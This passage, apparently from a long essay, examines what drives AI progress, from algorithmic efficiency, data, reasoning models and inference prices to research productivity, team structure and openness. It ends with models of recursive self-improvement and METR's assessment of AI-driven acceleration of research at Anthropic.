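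This result makes it impossible to split progress cleanly between hardware and software. Suppose a developer replaces an LSTM with a transformer and also uses a million times more compute. At the starting scale, the transformer needs an eighth of the compute that the LSTM does. On the fitted curves, a millionfold increase in compute is worth as much to a transformer as a 200-millionfold increase would be to an LSTM. If the developer switches first, the switch is worth a factor of 8, and the extra factor of 200 appears to come from compute. If the developer scales up first, the later switch is worth 8 × 200, or 1,600. The final model is the same, but software gets 10% of the credit in the first case and 35% in the second, because the factor of 200 depends on both the better algorithm and the added compute.

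The most valuable piece of software in the period was valuable mainly because it could use more hardware, which is very close to Sutton's bitter lesson.

The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. If developers keep training the same kind of transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, without any new invention, but doesn't grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63% would count growth in compute twice. If compute stopped growing, part of the measured software progress would stop too, which makes the times in the table of estimates too short.

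The evidence has serious limits. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and the team extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two values of α is 25% larger or smaller than they measured, the total gain could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even when the curves are fixed to match the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every case, so the finding about where the gains came from is more reliable than the estimate of their total size. LSTMs may also have done worse than they could, because researchers have spent years learning how to tune large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

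Even if the finding is right about 2012 to 2023, it may matter less for short-term forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and that compute changes too little in that time to distort the result much. He asked the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

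### Better data and longer reasoning

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before the main developers began to sell reasoning models. Each omission may leave out a lot of progress. If software improved tenfold a year, it would have improved about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. Epoch AI finds it hard to attribute a gain that large to network design, because the two models' designs don't look very different.

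The blogger Beren Millidge thinks most of the difference comes from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argues that the older Llama 2 would probably do better than the newer Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the spam of past years, but nobody tests for that. Developers now filter out such text and add material aimed at the skills they want, much of it generated by other models. He also notes that two data-labeling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from large AI developers.

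Direct tests suggest a smaller effect. In a large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the best dataset was ten times as efficient as older ones, but most collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another. Training on the output of a larger model can save much more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Such savings are partly an artifact of leaving out the compute used to train the larger model. The method works well for catching up with the leading model but poorly for overtaking it, which is one reason why estimates based on models that catch up, such as MIRI's, are so high.

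Reasoning models are a clearer break. Developers put a trained language model through reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and a program rewards correct answers. The model learns to write out its reasoning at length before it replies. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the first such models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute, although they cost more to run.

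The gain also appears in broader measures. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The Rosetta Stone study also found that progress had almost doubled in speed, but it dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Its method wrongly detects an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases that have none, so the exact month deserves little weight.

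Companies publish so little about the compute they use for this later stage of training that outsiders cannot tell how efficient it has become. The long data series that forecasters extrapolate therefore mostly describe the earlier stage, even though a growing share of progress comes from the later one.

### The price of using a model

All the efficiency figures so far concern training. The price of using a finished model has fallen faster than most estimates of training efficiency would suggest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

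In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. That is a fall of about 80-fold a year, much steeper than the typical seven- to tenfold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

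Hardware explains only a small part of this. If chips give 49% more computation per dollar each year, they account for about 16% of a 13-fold fall, again in logarithms. Better algorithms don't explain all the rest. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which makes training less efficient but every later answer cheaper. Profit margins can also shrink. Nils Lehr objected in a comment on the article that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors cover part of the cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach's group, put the price fall at five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, the group attributed about threefold a year to algorithms.

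*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares that figure with the threefold estimate from 2024 and a fourfold guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and notes that they agree well. The price study measures the cost of running models and the 2024 study measures the cost of training them, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

Price trends indicate when an existing ability will become cheap, not when a new one will appear. The measured decline also depends on which models are counted. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score, but many customers buy other models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) weights models by usage and finds that the price of a given quality fell by about 70% a year, or a little over threefold. The average price that customers paid fell by only 17% a year.

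These are prices for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of a completed task has not clearly fallen, because reasoning models write many more tokens before they answer.

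## Researchers, teams and institutions as the driver of progress

On one view, hardware and software are only the products of people's work, and the pace of progress depends on how many people work on a problem, how much money they have and how well they share what they learn. Moore's law fits this view quite well. From the early 1990s, chipmakers drew up shared roadmaps with dates for each new generation of chips, and their suppliers planned around those dates, so the law was partly a target.

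Economists express the idea in a short equation:

rate of improvement = research effort × research productivity

If ten engineers improve a product by 5% a year and twenty improve it by 10%, research productivity is constant. If twenty engineers still manage only 5%, productivity has halved. Steady improvement could therefore come from a constant workforce or from a growing one that finds each step harder.

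### Eighteen times the effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues applied this equation to Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. The law's two-year doubling, which had held since 1971, equals continuous growth of roughly 35% a year. To measure effort, they divided the total research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers by the pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

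By 2014 the number of researchers working to increase chip density was 18 times as high as in 1971, while density was growing at about the same rate. Research productivity had therefore fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

The size of the fall depends on which research spending the economists counted. When they counted only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggested was about semiconductors, the fall was eightfold. For Intel alone it was 347-fold, but Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects Intel's growth.

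Research productivity has also fallen in fields other than chips. It fell by about 5% a year for seed yields and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease, measured by the deaths that research prevented. Bloom and colleagues also checked the American economy as a whole, since new fields could make up for declines in existing ones. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. In a 2020 follow-up cited by the blog Nintil, Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund found similar declines in China and Germany.

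A slightly longer equation explains how research can get harder while progress stays exponential:

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For A to keep growing at a steady rate, S has to grow just fast enough to cancel the shrinking last term:

growth rate of A = growth rate of S / β

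The chip figures imply a β of about 0.2. If the industry had kept its workforce at its 1971 size, this equation predicts that chips would have become about 1,100 times denser by 2014, instead of three million times. Density would have kept rising, but not exponentially, and by 2014 it would have been taking almost eight years to double.

Anyone who extends Moore's law from 2014 to 2045 is assuming, on these figures, that the industry will increase its research effort by another factor of eight. This is a difficulty for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of technology speeds up work on the next. Chip designers in 2014 had far better computers than designers in 1971, and even with that help they needed 18 times the research effort to keep the same pace.

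Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. Chips were already tens of millions of times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it's hardly surprising that doubling their density again took more people. The objection to the word "harder" is right, because productivity rose about 165,000-fold over the same period if it is measured by the transistors each researcher adds to a chip instead of by percentage improvement. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. However, singularity forecasts extend percentage growth, so the percentage measure is the relevant one for them.

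A second complication is that two researchers may spend a year on the same idea. The economists allow for this duplication by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. With a power of three quarters, the fall in productivity shrinks from 18-fold to ninefold, which is still large.

### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, proposed that research gets harder because newcomers have to learn what their predecessors discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they must either study for longer or learn a narrower field, and people with narrow knowledge need colleagues who know the rest.

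Jones tested this on American patents. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the average team grew by about 17% per decade. In a 2010 study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, he found that those working at the end of the twentieth century were about six years older when they made their discoveries than those working at the start. An ageing population explains part of the increase, but he found that these innovators had also become less productive in their twenties.

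Papers show the same shift towards teams. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi studied 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Papers with two authors received 1.3 times as many citations as solo papers in the 1950s and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s. By the end of the period, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach a thousand citations.

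The advantage of teams is growing, as Jones's theory predicts, which means that some of the extra effort in research goes into coordinating specialists. This growth doesn't prove that adding people makes research better, because good scientists attract collaborators, and promising or well-funded projects attract large groups.

### Do large teams have smaller ideas?

Citation counts don't distinguish a paper that opens a new field from one that improves an old field. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) tried to separate the two in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They used an index based on what later authors cite:

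D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

For a given paper, a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both it and its references, and c is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If the paper makes earlier work obsolete, later papers cite it without its references, and D approaches 1. If it builds on earlier work, later papers cite both, and D approaches −1.

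Across more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, disruption (D) fell as teams grew. Solo authors and teams of five were equally likely to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but solo papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% for disruption. The same scientists also wrote less disruptive papers when they worked in larger teams, so differences between the people who join large and small teams don't fully explain the pattern.

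Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk then used a version of this index to measure change over time in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). Between 1945 and 2010 the average score of papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and by 100% in the physical sciences. The average fell because researchers published many more papers and patents that were not highly disruptive, while the number of highly disruptive ones per year stayed roughly constant. The decline is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem against Kurzweil's assumption that a new technology arrives whenever an old one levels off.

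Even the falling average is in dispute. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a paper with no recorded references gets a perfect score, because b and c are both zero. Old database entries often lack references that the original papers contain, and a plotting error had hidden these entries from the published charts. Without them, Holst's team found that the decline largely disappeared. Funk, Park and Leahey replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains even in their critics' data. Alexander Petersen and colleagues objected separately that reference lists have grown longer. The more sources a paper cites, the more later papers will cite at least one of them, which raises c and pushes D towards zero even if the science has not changed.

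The longer lists also make it risky to compare teams from different decades. The finding about small teams is more reliable because it can be based on comparisons between papers from the same year and field. However, the historical decline in disruption is weak evidence that science is slowing. The economists' figures on research productivity don't use citations, so this dispute doesn't affect them.

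### The collective brain

The number of researchers may matter less than how many of them can learn from one another. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that inventions come mostly from a "collective brain", in which people copy what works, recombine it and make lucky mistakes. In his view, a large and well-connected population invents more even if its members are no cleverer. This mechanism is close to Kremer's, but it depends on contact between people as well as their number.

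In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested whether larger populations had more kinds of tools, using ten traditional societies in the Pacific. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools for fishing and gathering seafood, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people and about five and a half times as many kinds of tools. Ten societies are a small sample, and larger islands may also have had more kinds of seafood to catch.

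Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2013) had volunteers copy a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and then pass on advice to the next group. After ten rounds, the worst performers with five predecessors to learn from did better than the best performers with only one.

Groups sometimes solve problems better when their members have less contact. Derex and Boyd (2016) gave groups a computer game in which players combined ingredients to make a medicine. Groups divided into subgroups that occasionally exchanged members found more complex solutions than groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work. In the fully connected groups, players copied an early success and stopped exploring the alternatives. AI research may have a similar weakness, since few people now work on anything other than tuning transformers.

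### Openness in AI

For most of its recent history, AI research was unusually open. The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024) that this openness, rather than an approaching singularity, explains why the field seems to move so fast. Researchers share their data and code and compete for the best score on a common test. Anyone can download the leading program, change one part and find out the same day whether it got better. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and thinks other sciences would speed up if they adopted it.

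In the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012, the best error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to about 2% in 2017, as each year's entrants built on the previous winners' methods. But entrants also used far more computing power each year, so it's unclear from the contest alone how much of the improvement came from sharing methods.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, saves much repeated work. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou (2024) estimated that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist. Their estimate measures money saved rather than faster discovery, but a laboratory that doesn't have to write its own tools can spend the time on research.

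Researchers post preprints online before any journal has reviewed them, so new methods spread within days. Eight researchers at Google described the transformer in a preprint in June 2017. OpenAI used the design in its first GPT model a year later and eventually became one of Google's main competitors. Companies began to keep more of their research private, probably because publishing it could help their competitors.

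### Has secrecy slowed the field?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its training data and the compute used, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying its most commercially important papers by six months. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal evidence but redacted most of what they had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

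Anthropic evidently believes that sharing would speed up its rivals. If five equal laboratories shared nothing and made the same discoveries in the same order, the leading laboratory would advance only as fast as a fifth of the researchers could. With the economists' allowance for duplicated work, that is about 30% of the speed the five could reach together, which is a rough upper limit on how much not sharing slows the field.

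The real loss must be much smaller, because staff take secrets to new employers and competitors can study a product once it is on sale. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025, with a detailed description of how to train one. Secrecy therefore delayed the rest of the field by about four months, plus however long OpenAI had used the method internally before the release.

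AI progress also sped up after 2024, while the leading companies were publishing less. Nobody knows how fast the field would have moved if those companies had shared their research openly and had the same budgets. Openness might also have reduced the budgets, since investors are less likely to fund discoveries that competitors can use for free.

Other industries provide better evidence. Heidi Williams (2013) compared human genes that the public Human Genome Project sequenced first with genes that the company Celera sequenced first and protected for up to two years. Celera's protection reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20% to 30%, even after the data became free. Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War, and found that secrecy held back inventions that would have built on them.

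Pooling research can also save money. In the late 1980s American chipmakers set up Sematech, a consortium for joint research on manufacturing. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996) estimated that its members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, apparently without falling behind, because they no longer duplicated each other's work.

### DeepMind's explanation for its own success

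In October 2026 Google DeepMind had to explain why its model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend of the laboratory's own capability index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the laboratory credited more compute and organisational investment. Another possible cause was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the laboratory's AI research.

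Outside tests also showed a large jump. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model scores 53 on an index of general ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model. The jump is somewhat less sudden than it looks, because Google had not released a large model for more than seven months and one of its smaller models had already reached 41. Argon also writes 62,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for Astra, so part of its score may come from longer reasoning.

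DeepMind's account is a reason not to read too much into one company's scores, because the people with the best view of the laboratory's work could explain an above-trend model without any acceleration from AI. But if compute and organisational investment rose together, a single model can't show how much each contributed, or whether the organisation mattered at all.

Explanations of this kind are also very flexible. In August, 肖's *谷歌AI人事动荡* (2026) blamed organisational conflict for DeepMind's troubles. Gemini 4 was late, several senior researchers had left to found a company, and DeepMind was competing with Google's cloud business for resources. Within seven weeks, Argon had matched OpenAI's best public model. Training a large model takes months, so that summer's change of leadership can hardly have produced most of the improvement. By the end of November, DeepMind's new head was crediting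 AI's help in building its successors, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026).

### What a researcher is worth

Compute is much easier to measure than research effort. An arithmetic operation is the same everywhere, whereas one researcher may contribute as much as fifty others, or little without a particular colleague. Brundage suggested in 2015 that models of AI progress should include human effort in "quality-adjusted research years", or use funding as a rough substitute. Neither measures whether people talk to each other or whether managers back the right project. A promising field also attracts money and talent, so a study that finds more researchers where progress is fast may have cause and effect the wrong way round.

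Natural experiments help show how much individual researchers matter, because something unrelated to the research changes who does it. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly in mid-career. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was no greater for those who had worked with the dead scientist most recently or most often, which suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas more than help with the work.

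In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Fabian Waldinger compared how losing scientists and losing buildings affected the research output of university departments. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German and Austrian universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on how well a department's research was going. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. Output stayed lower for decades after the loss of scientists, but recovered after the loss of buildings.

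That is good evidence that people mattered more than facilities, although the gap looks larger because the dismissed scientists were better than average. It's less clear that the result carries over to AI, because AI researchers need chips to test almost any idea, whereas a mathematician in 1940 needed little more than a library.

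## AI that speeds up AI research

A company has to find and train human researchers, but it can run as many copies of an AI model as its chips allow. If AI can do the research that improves AI, each improvement also enlarges the workforce that makes the next one. This feedback could produce the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described, but only if the AI workforce grows faster than the research gets harder.

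A small model makes the condition exact. Let E be the total research effort so far and A the level of AI software. Software improves as effort accumulates, and AI supplies the effort:

A = E^r

dE/dt = cA

Here c is a constant and r is the return to research. Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but by then the AI workforce does twice as much work in a month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

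If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much effort as the one before but takes 0.79 times as long. When the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9.5 and the third 7.6, and an infinite series of doublings takes about 58 months in total. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort as the one before and takes 1.35 times as long.

| Months taken | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
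|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 16 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Third doubling | 22 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Tenth doubling | 174 | 12 | 1.5 |
| First ten doublings together | 642 | 120 | 52 |
| All doublings together | infinite | infinite | 58 |

This model assumes that machines do all the research, whatever the value of r. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but with r at 0.7, the machines in the model take 53 years to improve software a thousandfold. A high r alone doesn't cause an explosion either. The chip industry's record implies an r of about 5, yet progress in chips never became explosive, because chips do little of the research on their successors.

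### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The model also assumes that software is the only input to research. But researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute, and better software doesn't produce more chips. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million AI systems doing research will spend most of their time waiting for compute.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A company that minimises its costs will then use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and extra thinking can largely make up for missing experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back the other. With equal weights on compute K and labour L, the standard formula is

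research effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how much research effort rises if a company adds labour but no compute.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100 | 2.0× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000 | 2.0× | 32× | 266× |

At σ = 0.5 even an infinite workforce can only double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the condition for an explosion when compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires software to make further discoveries so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would have set one off by themselves, which they find fairly implausible.

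They then tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. A regression of compute per employee on relative prices gives a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

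But models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the leading models needed more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second regression in which researchers need near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the companies kept paying it. This regression estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments doesn't speed up research.

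The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI split its compute in 2024, and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, even though the second regression is about that number. Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff.

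### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, found a way to test for the feedback without knowing σ. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour or compute. This is weaker than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capability reaching infinity in finite time. In their model it requires

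return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to software > 1

The return to research is again r, which the paper estimates by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly tripled every year, so the estimate is 1. The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The remaining unknown is how much each extra point raises research productivity. The condition requires an increase of at least 15% per point.

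Cunningham and colleagues estimate from AI engineers' reports of their own productivity that each point has raised that productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each doubling of software raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.5, and the acceleration would fade without more people and chips. They add that the 9% figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

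This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues used the 2024 estimate of threefold a year, but also list Epoch AI's newer guess of tenfold. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

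Even an acceleration that passes the test can stop. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step infinitely efficient halves the total compute, and further progress then depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will be better at some parts of research than others. It should help most where a program can easily check the answer, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new network designs. For the same reason, AI could improve quickly at research on algorithms but much more slowly at ordinary work. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses Cunningham's related point that AI can do research autonomously and still run into diminishing returns, in which case human researchers remain worth paying.

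The model leaves out money at this stage. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and those chips can allow more experiments where too few are being run. This loop already operates inside AI companies, but its speed is limited by how quickly factories and power stations can be built.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR has since looked for the acceleration directly at Anthropic, which says it is happening. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment.

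The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

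The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the choices behind the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on many of the tests, which makes further gains harder to see.

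METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

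Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues had asked AI companies to publish these numbers. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

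Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that statement gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. It also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

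### Did AI cause the jump?

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), gives the best explanation of Anthropic's recent acceleration that doesn't involve AI speeding up research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that to AI doing research, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the gain from training on reasoning, a year later than OpenAI's.

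This explanation fits several of METR's results. If Anthropic was catching up, the acceleration should look smaller when other developers' models are included, and it does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. METR itself suspected other causes in late 2025. It claims that AI now sustains a pace that something else may have started, but the public evidence can't show whether that pace needed any help from AI.

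A one-off jump is another possibility. Mythos, a larger line of models that Anthropic introduced in 2026, scored far above its predecessors. That spring, Todd thought it was too early to tell a jump from a trend (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models' results could still reflect a jump, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. So a jump explains part of the 1.9, but probably not all of it.

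Anthropic's own reports suggest that AI helps its staff a great deal. According to *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a July post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents at least double what a researcher gets done. But higher staff productivity does not necessarily speed up overall AI progress by the same amount, because progress also depends on compute.

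### Looking for a speed-up elsewhere

Anthropic's experience may not be typical. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant overall acceleration of the laboratory's research, though DeepTech reports that the laboratory's new head was crediting AI's help by the end of November. If powerful coding agents were enough to double the pace of progress, DeepMind should have seen a clear effect too, which is one more reason to take the catching-up explanation seriously.

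Public discoveries offer a check that doesn't depend on any company's internal data. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the pace of discovery. They found that the discovery of security flaws had sped up dramatically. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the count rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, although its progress is harder to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, nearly doubled between January and July.

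The note tracked seven long-running records and found no clear speedup in algorithmic progress, which matters most for an intelligence explosion. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and a language model was credited in only one small change to its code. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI made five of the improvements, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. AI also set a speed record for training an image classifier, but the 23% cut in training time was not unusually large by past standards.

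The public record probably understates what happens inside AI companies. They have good reason to keep training improvements secret, and Anthropic limits how much its public models help with building large language models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

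### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, thinks the doubling is much more significant than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she infers from it how much AI must be speeding up the researchers.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the acceleration in effective compute has to come from software, so software's growth rate must more than double. Cotra estimates a factor of two to three. Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so research effort rises as the square root of labour. To speed up software two- to threefold, AI must then multiply labour by four to nine. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises the labour multiplier to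 about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. A tenfold gain in this sense would give each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is worth much more than nine new colleagues. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is that superintelligence would arrive within a year if such gains keep compounding.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weak support, because the ten depends on assumptions that could easily be different. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software normally improves threefold, software progress must speed up 3.5-fold to double overall progress. That requires 12 times as much labour, before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. If software normally improves tenfold a year, labour has to rise only about sevenfold. Earlier reports by technical workers also varied widely, from 1.4-fold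 in one survey to fourfold at Anthropic.

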